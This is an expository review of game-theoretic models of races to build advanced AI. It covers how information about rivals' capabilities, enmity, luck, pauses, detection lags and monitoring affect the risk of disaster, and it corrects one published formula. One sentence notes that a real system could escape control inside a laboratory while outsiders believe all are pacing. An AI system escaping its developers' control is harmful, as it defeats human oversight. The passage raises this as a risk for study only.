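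The two risks are no longer equal when μ is above 1, because a safety level can't exceed 1. If μ is 2, half the winner's capability never exceeds 1, so a winner with private information can turn its whole advantage into safety. With public information, the gap exceeds 1 in a quarter of pairs, and the excess adds no safety because the leader is already perfectly safe. Large gaps therefore no longer make up for close matches, and the risk is 0.42 with public information and 0.33 with private information.

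Armstrong and colleagues explain why the difference persists at high values of μ. With private information, only weak teams cut corners, so the winner does so only if every team is weak, and the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, even a strong leader cuts corners if its closest rival is nearly as strong, and the chance of this falls only in proportion to 1/μ. When μ is 10 and e is 1, both teams are weak enough to cut corners in 4% of pairs, but the teams are close enough for the leader to do so in 19%.

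Lower enmity can make public information safer. A runner-up that doesn't much mind losing will give up even when the gap is small, but only if it can see the gap. When μ is 1, the winner is more careful under public information than under private information if the runner-up has less than 1/(1 + e) of the leader's capability. This is true of half of all pairs when e is 1, and two-thirds when e is 0.5. On average, public information is safer until μ reaches 1.67 when e is 0.5, and until μ reaches 2.17 when e is 0.25.

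These averages can be a poor guide to a particular race. Suppose e and μ are both 1 and the leader's capability is 0.9. With private information, the risk is 0.55 whatever the other team's capability. If both capabilities become public, the risk falls to 0.20 when the other team's capability is 0.1, but rises to 0.90 when it is 0.8.

### What the teams are ignorant of

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Only the part about their own capabilities always holds, and they acknowledge later in the paper that public information can be safer than private information when μ and e are low. In the safest case, teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', so that case can't show whether uncertainty about rivals makes a race safer. Comparing private with public information isolates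 that uncertainty, and which of the two is safer depends on μ and e.

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to not knowing their own capability, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the case in which teams do not know their own capability as a lower limit on what states know, because a real state probably has some idea of how to build the technology.

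The 2013 argument also fits the model badly. If nobody knows how hard AI is, all the teams share the same uncertainty, whereas the model gives each team an independent capability. A team could be very unsure how long the work will take and still know that it has twice its rival's staff and computers. It would then know roughly where it stood, so it would not be in the state of complete ignorance that is safest in the model.

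### A certain win and a single move

Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that the team with the highest score always wins. Oddly, this assumption can keep the risk well above zero even when teams are nearly indifferent to who wins. With two teams, private information and a μ of 1, the risk falls only to 0.33 as enmity approaches zero. Yet if enmity were exactly zero, all the teams could choose total safety and none would have a reason to change.

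The risk remains because the scores are so close together. When e is 0.1, every score lies between 0 and 0.09, so a team can overtake 11% of its possible rivals by lowering its safety level by 0.01. Even a small dislike of losing is then enough to justify lowering safety. In the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, any amount of luck removes this problem, and safety approaches 1 as enmity disappears. The assumption that the highest score always wins therefore probably explains the high risk of friendly races with private information, as well as part of the advantage of public information at low enmity.

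Each team also chooses its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same result gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. But to do this, teams would have to see each other's safety levels, which would reveal their capabilities and so make private information public. With two teams and an enmity of 1, for example, a team that saw its rival settle on a safety level of 0.3 could infer a capability of 0.6.

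In a one-move race, teams also cannot hold back on condition that their rivals do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any time. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Ignorance of a rival's progress is harmful in this model, although it can make the one-move race safer.

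### When a team chooses what to reveal

Armstrong and colleagues fix in advance what each team knows, but teams partly control what their rivals know. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. A warning lets others prepare defences, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress. The rival may then speed up its own research, because it still has a chance to catch up. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so it is more likely to stay silent.

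Suppose 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 50% likely to be advanced. A laboratory gains 2 by warning but also loses an amount that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses a further 2 and a less advanced one a further 1. Ding's formulas then imply that advanced laboratories warn 10% of the time and less advanced ones 15%, and that the rival speeds up after half of all warnings.

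If a subsidy raises the benefit of warning from 2 to 3, these rates rise to 15% and 22.5%, but the rival now speeds up after 75% of warnings. Exactly half the warnings come from advanced laboratories in both cases, so the rival's belief about a laboratory that issues a warning does not change. Someone who looked only at the warnings would not notice that the race had sped up. The subsidy could still reduce the risk of an accident if the extra defences lowered that risk by more than the extra speed raised it.

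### Enmity can change

In the original model, every team has the same fixed enmity towards every other, a number that combines how much a team dislikes losing with how bad it thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a team values a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −9. Compared with a safe win, losing lowers its payoff by 1 and a disaster lowers it by 10, so its enmity is the ratio of the two, 0.1. A team that comes to fear disaster more will therefore act as though it had become friendlier to its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses separate numbers for the winner's advantage and the harm from a disaster, and that harm can exceed the value of a safe win.

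Competitors can also lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by adding a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose two firms have an enmity of 1, pledge half the prize, and value each donated dollar at 80% of a dollar they keep. A safe win is then worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.4 to the loser, who would get nothing without the pledge. The firms behave as though their enmity were 0.56.

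If μ is 1 and capabilities are public, this pledge reduces the risk of disaster from 0.67 to 0.45. It also raises each firm's average payoff from 0.17 to 0.36, because a smaller share of the prize is worth more when disaster is less likely to destroy it. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from a pledge after learning each other's capabilities. But the pledge works only if everyone trusts the winner to pay, and a firm with a very powerful AI might be able to resist courts that tried to enforce it.

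### More rivals and scarcer resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always makes the race more dangerous when there is no information or public information. With private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. When e is 0.5 and μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72. When μ is 4, the same change lowers the risk slightly, from 0.047 to 0.040, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

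Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, base their model of the race on resources and the number of firms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

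Firms also expect to benefit on average from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but keep racing anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so as long as others are racing, it may as well try to win.

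Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety, so limits on computing power could reduce it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help. According to UChicago Harris, a private firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too. Rivals would need to know something about the firm's plans, so secrecy could prevent such a commitment.

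The effect of adding rivals depends on whose mistakes can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every competitor ends up with a working technology and that the least careful one determines the risk. He finds that competitors are most reckless when there are only two, provided they value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. With more rivals, a small cut in one competitor's precautions is less likely to change who wins, so that competitor gains less by making it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If losers also test or release dangerous technology, the risk is higher than the winner's safety level suggests.

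## How luck in the race decides whether knowledge makes it safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a score of 0.51 always beats a team with a score of 0.50. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online 2023, print 2024) add luck to this race. They conclude that making capabilities public reduces the risk of disaster unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Their model supports this conclusion less well than it seems to, because its formula for private information does not fit the rest of the model.

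### A race that the weaker side can win

Two states compete, and each state's score is again its capability minus its safety level. If one state's score exceeds its rival's by g, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows, the probability that the state with the higher score wins approaches 1.

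Suppose two states are equally capable and one of them takes every precaution. The other's chance of winning then depends on how many precautions it drops:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning if it lowers safety by 0.1 | Chance of winning if it takes no precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% |
| 4 | 60% | 98% |
| 7 | 67% | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The payoffs are the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and e again stands for enmity. A state with safety level s that wins with probability p against a rival with safety level t has an expected payoff of ps + (1 − p)(1 − e)t.

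Lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises the state's chance of winning by mp(1 − p)ε. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)t, so the state gains mp(1 − p)ε(s − (1 − e)t). It also loses pε, because disaster becomes more likely in the races it would have won anyway. The state stops lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when m(1 − p)(s − (1 − e)t) = 1.

With public information, each state's safety level satisfies this condition, given the other's. Equally matched rivals each win half the time and choose the same safety level, so s = 2/(em), capped at 1. There is no simple formula for unequal rivals. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the laggard's approaches (1 − e) times the leader's.

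With no information, both states choose s = μ/(2eR), again with a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest possible capability. R is the probability that a rival's capability plus the difference in the two sides' luck still lies between 0 and μ. Without luck, R is 1 and the formula matches Armstrong and colleagues'. More luck lowers R, which makes states safer.

When information is private, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the safety level of a state with capability x as the integral of F(c)ᵉ over all c up to x, divided by F(x)ᵉ, where F(c) is the probability that the rival's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c. More capable states are again more careful.

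### What states do when they learn the gap

Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart relax, because cutting corners would rarely change who wins. States that discover they are close cut corners, because a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. When e is 0.9, the conditions above give these average safety levels for the winner:

| Gap in capability | Unlimited decisiveness | m = 7 | m = 4 |
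|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Luck makes close races much safer but lopsided ones more dangerous. At a gap of 0.9 and an m of 7, the leader can't be sure of winning, so it lowers its safety level to 0.92. The laggard's safety level is only 0.26, and it wins 16% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the risk of disaster rises with decisiveness (m) when states have no information or private information, unless the risk is zero. With public information it usually rises too, though in their simulations it falls slightly once m is above 20. They also prove that no information is never riskier than private information.

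In the main example, where μ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, private information is riskier than public information when m is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier draft of the paper, gives an average risk of 0.36 with private information and 0.31 with public information when m is 4. When m is 7, the risk is 0.45 with private information and 0.47 with public information.

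Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the flip to how quickly safety recovers as decisiveness, m, falls. For evenly matched rivals, giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning at a rate of m/4, so halving m halves the incentive to do so. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to average over all the rivals it might face. When m is high, a small cut in safety makes a large difference against the few rivals that are almost evenly matched with it. When m is lower, the same cut makes a smaller difference against more rivals. These changes partly cancel, so a fall in m gives the state less reason to become more careful.

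### A problem with the private-information formula

Making μ very small provides a test of the three safety rules. Both states then have practically the same capability and know it, so all three information cases describe the same race and should give the same safety level. When e is 1 and m is at least 2, the rules for no information and public information both give 2/m, but the rule for private information gives only 1.39/m.

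The difference comes from a step in the proof that treats the rival as if it chose its safety level already knowing how lucky it would be. In the race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, luck comes afterwards. A direct solution takes the balance between gain and cost from the start of this section and averages it over all the rivals a state might face. For their main example, this produces a lower risk:

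| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, direct solution | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the direct solution, private information is safer than public information at both values of m, and the ranking no longer flips near 6. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities differ very little, the ranking flips the other way, with private information slightly safer in moderately decisive races and public information safer in very decisive ones.

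Emery-Xu and colleagues base policy advice on the published ranking. They recommend openness about capabilities early in research, when progress is uncertain, and see more benefit in secrecy near the end. In the model, luck does discourage corner-cutting, and revealing a close match is dangerous. But this does not establish that openness is generally safer when luck matters, and in their own example it is less safe.

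### The threshold when luck plays no part

If the higher score always wins, public information is riskier than private information once μ passes a threshold that depends on enmity (e). Emery-Xu and colleagues give this threshold as ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e), which is 2.42 when e is 0.5, but the risk formulas of Armstrong and colleagues imply a square instead of a cube. With two teams and μ of at least 1 + e, the risk is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) with private information and (3eμ − e²)/(3μ²) with public information. These are equal when μ = ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e), which is 1.67 when e is 0.5.

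The squared formula holds only when enmity, e, is at most about 0.62, because above that the threshold falls below 1 + e and a different risk formula applies. When e is 0.9, the correct threshold is 1.44, whereas the cubed formula would give 2.84. The μ in Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example is also 1.44, so private and public information are equally risky there when decisiveness is unlimited.

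### When the loser can also cause a disaster

A state that loses the race may still have run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's weight, γ, lies between 0.5 and 1, and is 1 in the original race.

With no information, lowering γ from 1 multiplies the safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless it was already at its maximum. In the main example with unlimited decisiveness, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces safety from 0.80 to 0.44 and raises the risk of disaster from 0.20 to 0.56. Each state still gives up speed for each precaution, but now receives only part of the benefit when it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to cutting carbon emissions, where each country is tempted to leave the effort to others.

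When states know their own capabilities and enmity is below 1, sharing responsibility also makes weak states more careful, because their precautions count even if they lose. The greatest danger then comes from moderately strong states, which are more likely to win. In their Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager therefore suggest that policymakers concerned about losers' accidents should pay more attention to highly capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

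A careless competitor can also make a careful one act less safely. In a version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, a state lowers its safety level if its rival fears disaster less than it does.

### When a visible laggard gambles

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, close races are the most dangerous because precautions slow every state by the same amount. In reality, a state that knows more about a technology may use it more safely without losing performance. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model this possibility and find that a laggard can be more dangerous than an evenly matched competitor.

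In the model, two states see each other's level of knowledge, which rises at random from 1 to 3. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

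Suppose a laggard is certain to lose unless it deploys now, which would give it a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Winning is better for it than losing by e, its enmity, and a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − e. It therefore deploys if 0.03e is more than 0.11(1 − e), or when e is above about 0.79. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful version that it understood better, with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster, so helping it catch up could make the race safer.

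Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard gambles only if enmity and the performance of its less advanced technology are both high enough. At lower enmity, it would rather lose than gamble. If its technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, it also waits. In these cases, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because the former laggard now has something worth deploying. Knowing that a rival is behind is therefore reassuring only if one also knows how much it minds losing and what it could do with the technology it already has.

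Making a technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and the race starts with one state ahead. If the most powerful version available to a state causes a disaster in more than about 20% of attempts, neither state deploys it before mastering the technology, but if the rate is below about 17%, both always deploy it early. Cutting the rate from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk. These results describe the safest equilibrium, so states that fail to coordinate on it could do worse.

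### Whether uncertainty makes a pause easier

Luck can also affect whether countries race at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* studies two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically valuable mental work. If a country races and wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing improves its chance of winning according to the same logistic formula, with uncertainty σ in place of 1/m.

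Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 above the laggard's, a safe loss is worth nothing, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If σ is 0.1, racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. That gain justifies the risk, so the laggard races. The leader still pauses, because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe.

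If σ is 0.2, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning only from 27% to 44%. The laggard already has a reasonable chance without taking the risk, so both countries pause. More uncertainty about who would win can therefore make restraint worthwhile for the laggard, even if the gap between the countries and the danger of the technology stay the same.

The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in its formula one country always wins, so σ affects only which country wins. Both countries also know exactly how far apart they are. The paper conjectures that a pause would be easier if they didn't, citing a result by Armstrong and colleagues, but it does not model this. That result supports the conjecture only weakly, because the teams in its safest case don't know even their own capability.

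### What decisiveness means for AI

According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, how decisive a race to build advanced AI would be depends on whether progress requires more computing power or new ideas. If developers only need to scale up known methods, the one with the most computing power has a large and fairly reliable advantage, especially if important new abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. If they still need ideas that nobody has found, a smaller laboratory may find them first, which makes the race less decisive. The draft suggests that unpredictable progress could therefore be safer than steady progress.

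Nobody can estimate m by counting how often the weaker side wins, because a race to a transformative technology happens only once. Observing how careful competitors are doesn't reveal m either, because the safety level of equally matched rivals, 2/(em), depends only on the product of enmity and decisiveness. Laboratories with an enmity of 0.9 and an m of 4 would choose the same safety level as friendlier ones with an enmity of 0.3 and an m of 12. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out in their forum summary that leading AI laboratories published results about their capabilities while continuing to invest in safety. They take this as a sign that luck matters, but low enmity could also explain the investment in safety.

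The value of m also depends on how much precautions slow development, because the model measures scores in units of the speed that a state gains by dropping all its precautions. If engineers found a way to take the same precautions with half the loss of speed, the effect would be the same as halving m and doubling μ. Estimating decisiveness therefore requires estimating this loss of speed, which may differ between laboratories and change from year to year.

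Other researchers choose values that fit an assumed model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, calculates how much competition contributes to the pressure to race during a calibrated period of rapid AI progress. Such a calculation can show which assumptions matter most, but its results can be no more reliable than the calibration.

It is also unclear which information case fits AI best. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, which reflects the gap between AI firms' released and internal systems. Competitors then have public information about past capabilities and private information about current ones.

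Competitors' beliefs about decisiveness may matter more than its true value, since they choose their precautions before they know how the race will end. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest gauging these beliefs by how confidently governments and scientists predict progress. Confident predictions probably mean that they expect extra effort to produce results reliably, so unfounded hype could lead them to take fewer precautions for an advantage that doesn't exist. Even a state that thinks luck will decide the race might take fewer precautions if it believes its rival thinks otherwise.

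## Stopping a dangerous race when rivals cannot see each other stop

In January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said they would favour a pause in AI development if all their competitors paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, from July 2026, begins with these remarks and examines why such a pause is difficult. In most of the dangerous races described so far, each side chooses its safety level once, so it cannot respond to a rival's restraint. In the paper's model, firms can respond, but only if they find out that the rival has stopped.

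### Where a visible race ends

Two equally able firms advance a technology at the same steady speed. Either can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

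If one firm stops while the two are level, the other can raise all its later profits by a small percentage by continuing for a moment, but it risks losing everything. The second firm should therefore stop once the hazard is at least as high as the rate at which continuing makes its profits grow. The race's ceiling is the first moment when the hazard is that high.

If each firm sees the other stop immediately, neither goes past the ceiling. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If it carries on instead, the extra profit isn't worth the risk even in the best case, where the rival stays where it is. Before the ceiling, a rival that saw the firm stop would carry on and take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh describe the ceiling as the stopping point of a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop.

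In one example, two firms share a market. Advancing makes the market more valuable to a firm at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time. It also wins customers from the rival, which adds 0.5 to the rate when the firms are level, for a total of 0.8. The hazard after the race has lasted for time t is 0.2e^(0.4t), which reaches 0.8 at a ceiling of t = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4, or about 3.5. If the firms always split the market equally, whatever their technology, only the 0.3 would count, and the ceiling would be ln(0.3/0.2)/0.4, or about 1.0.

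A race to 3.5 has a 78% chance of ending in disaster, compared with 22% for a race to 1.0. Both firms would be better off if they could commit to stopping at 1.0, because any customers one firm gains come from the other. If they discount the future at a rate of 0.1, going on to 3.5 lowers each firm's expected payoff by 31%. Some races end below the ceiling, with the firms stopping at different times, but in this example at least one firm always goes beyond 1.9. Adding rivals raises the ceiling, since each firm then has more customers to win. With five firms sharing the market by the same rule, the ceiling would be 4.3.

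The ceiling exists because stopping ends the danger. If the danger stayed at its final level after both firms stopped, a firm would lose less by continuing, because it would face most of the risk anyway. Fudenberg and Koh show that it would then compare its profit growth with the rate at which the hazard was rising, divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. A severe but constant danger would therefore give it no reason to stop. In the example, this ratio never reaches 0.4, so it can't outweigh a profit growth of 0.8, and the ceiling disappears.

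### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose that when a firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay, called the detection lag. Until the news arrives, the rival can't tell whether the firm is still racing.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with two firms that are already past the ceiling, so each would stop as soon as it learned that the other had. If the unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year. The hazard is 1, so a disaster happens after a year of racing on average. Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

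If both firms stop now, each can expect the equivalent of 10 years of current profits. If both race until disaster strikes, each can expect only 1.18 years. A firm that stops while its rival never does can expect 0.74, because it falls behind and still faces the danger. A firm that stops first is therefore betting that its rival will find out before disaster strikes. If the rival will stop once it finds out, and that takes one year on average, stopping first is worth 4.68. If it takes 15 years on average, stopping first is worth 1.18, the same as racing.

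If the lag is longer than 15 years, racing forever is an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by being the first to stop, and a disaster is then certain. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium. Because a disaster takes only one year on average, news that takes 15 years would arrive in time in just one case out of 16, but the reward is large enough to justify stopping first. The 15-year limit would be half as long if firms discounted the future at 20% a year, and longer if the technology were more dangerous.

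Fast news of a rival's stopping rules out racing forever, but it also tempts each firm to stop second. A firm that continues until it hears that its rival has stopped ends up slightly ahead, so each waits for the other, as in a war of attrition. But if the news takes an average of 0.01 years, or about four days, to arrive, stopping second is worth only 0.07 years of profit more than stopping first. Each firm loses about as much if both race for another four days.

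Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news travels fast enough, firms' average overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. In this example, if the news takes a day on average, the average overshoot is at most 15 days. A short lag therefore does little harm if each firm is sure that the other would stop on hearing the news.

### Rivals who might never stop

A firm may doubt that its rival will stop, because the rival could be reckless or might not believe in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this by adding a chance that the rival never stops, whatever it sees. They use "trust" to mean a firm's belief that its rival is not of this kind. In a war of attrition over a prize, a small chance of meeting such a rival can determine who gives way, but in this race it can prevent any firm from stopping.

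One way for firms to stop is for both to do so at the same moment, each relying on the other without waiting for proof. But each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Suppose confirmation takes two years on average. If the rival stops, stopping on time is worth 10 to a firm, while waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45. If the rival never stops, stopping on time is worth 0.74 and waiting is worth 1.18. A firm therefore stops on time only if it thinks there is at least an 8.7% chance that the rival will too.

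Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. If the rival stops once it hears, the first firm gets 3.24, which is 2.07 more than it would get by racing. If the rival never stops, the first firm gets 0.44 less than it would by racing. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the firm believes there is at least a 17.4% chance that the rival will follow.

When trust is below 8.7%, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain even if both firms would have been willing to stop together. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 17.4%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would stop first if it thought the other would otherwise race on. Two willing firms may still fail to stop, because each may hold out in the hope that the other stops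 first. When trust is 50%, the chance that they fail in this way is at most 4.4%.

Changing the detection lag moves the thresholds in opposite directions:

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 3 months | 28.6% | 6.3% |

When firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a willing rival responds sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped, so it needs more trust in the rival to stop without it.

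Suppose trust is slightly above 8%. If the lag is longer than about 2.3 years, the firms can stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If better monitoring brings the lag below 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof, and neither trusts the other enough to stop first, so nobody stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about seven months. Better monitoring can therefore do harm if it doesn't shorten the lag enough.

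The improvement may do no harm. With a long lag, racing forever was also an equilibrium, so the firms might never have reached the outcome that the improvement removes. The thresholds are low in this example because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of success is worth taking. Firms with less to lose from a disaster would need more trust before stopping.

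A firm would also lose less by stopping first if it could start again. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a leading laboratory should consider pausing alone, with a promise to resume training if others don't follow. Its staff could meanwhile work on safety and products. The laboratory would lose some ground to a rival that kept going, but not the whole race. Irving concedes that companies may find this promise no easier to make than a promise simply to pause, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. A rival that keeps going may be unwilling to stop, or may just doubt that the pause is real.

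The ceiling also might not hold if firms could start again. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could persuade firms to stop before reaching the ceiling, but could also keep a race going beyond it.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two firms that can advance at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, so a pause does not end the danger until safety research catches up. Pacing means that both firms advance at the same speed as safety research, and racing means that both go at full speed.

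Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profits by about 30% and lowers its rival's by about 25%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, firms discount the future at 10% a year, and the hazard is constant once capability passes the safe level. Profits then grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster if both firms race than if both pace. The firms therefore race when the hazard is below 2.5% a year, even though they can see each other perfectly.

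A firm whose rival's speed is fixed gains more from racing, because it doesn't suffer from extra progress by the rival. Its profits grow 15 percentage points a year faster. When the hazard is between 2.5% and 15%, racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria, and a firm wants to hold back only if its rival does too. Above 15%, a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less by waiting for it. At three-quarters of full speed, both limits would be half as high.

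Pacing is harder to start when one firm is ahead, because the leader has to let its rival catch up. If safety research is far behind, the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

When the firms are level, the threat of a race can keep them both at the safe speed. Each firm stays at that speed until it sees the other go faster, and then races from then on. This threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that new capabilities stay inside a firm for a fixed time before release. Until release, these capabilities earn no profit, create no danger and are invisible to the rival. A firm that builds a lead in secret can keep it permanently by continuing to race, because racing is the fastest either firm can go.

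The longest lag at which pacing can survive depends on the danger. With the numbers above, their formulas give:

| Hazard beyond the safe level, per year | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 2% | none, since both prefer to race |
| 3% | 6 months |
| 5% | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 8.9 years |
| 15% or more | any lag |

With a hazard of 5% and a lag of 2.6 years, a firm that broke the arrangement would gain a lead equal to 1.3 years of full-speed work. Its profits would be 38% higher than if the two firms were level in the race. A longer lag would make the lead large enough to outweigh the danger of the race that follows.

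In *Racing to Ruin*, the detection lag hurts a firm that stops, because its rivals are slow to learn that it has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the lag helps a firm that speeds up, because its rivals are slow to notice. Both effects discourage restraint, but the second model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it assumes that a capability can do no damage before its release. A real system could escape control inside the laboratory while outsiders still thought that everyone was pacing.

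### Shortening the lag

Firms may benefit from committing to show rivals what they have built before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies, such as the research organisation METR, could make this possible. In the model, an evaluator shortens the delay before rivals learn what a firm has built only if they hear its findings and believe them. An evaluator that reports only to the company's board might improve safety in other ways, but it would not help a rival decide whether to keep pacing.

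A lag that is short enough at the start of a pause may later become too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development but could secretly continue it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other has to respond. The agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's calculations, matching safety research that both countries can verify keeps the agreement viable until month 25.5, while halving the cost of monitoring keeps it viable until month 31.8.

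*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, considers what would happen if every AI laboratory published all its findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. In the paper's main scenario, three laboratories would then take 69 months to get through a period of rapid progress that would otherwise take them 18. Publication is a stronger remedy than monitoring because it eliminates a lead instead of just revealing it. In practice, however, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

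### Hidden strength and hidden restraint

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when competitors are ignorant about ability. Ignorance makes restraint harder in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, but there the firms know they are equally able and don't know whether their rival is still advancing or has sped up.

The two cases also differ in whether competitors can respond to each other. Teams that choose only once cannot respond to a rival's restraint, so information can change only how careful they are. Firms that can respond may hold back because they expect a rival to do the same, but they lose that reason if they would take a long time to detect whether the rival had done so. It is therefore consistent to think that revealing two laboratories' capabilities could make them less careful and that revealing a pause by one could persuade the other to pause.

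In principle, an inspector could reveal that a firm has paused without revealing its capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only that its rival has stopped, not when it stopped or how far it had got. Once the race has passed its ceiling, that is enough for the firm to stop too, because it then wants to stop regardless of those details. Before the ceiling, the news could have the opposite effect, because the firm would continue and take the lead.

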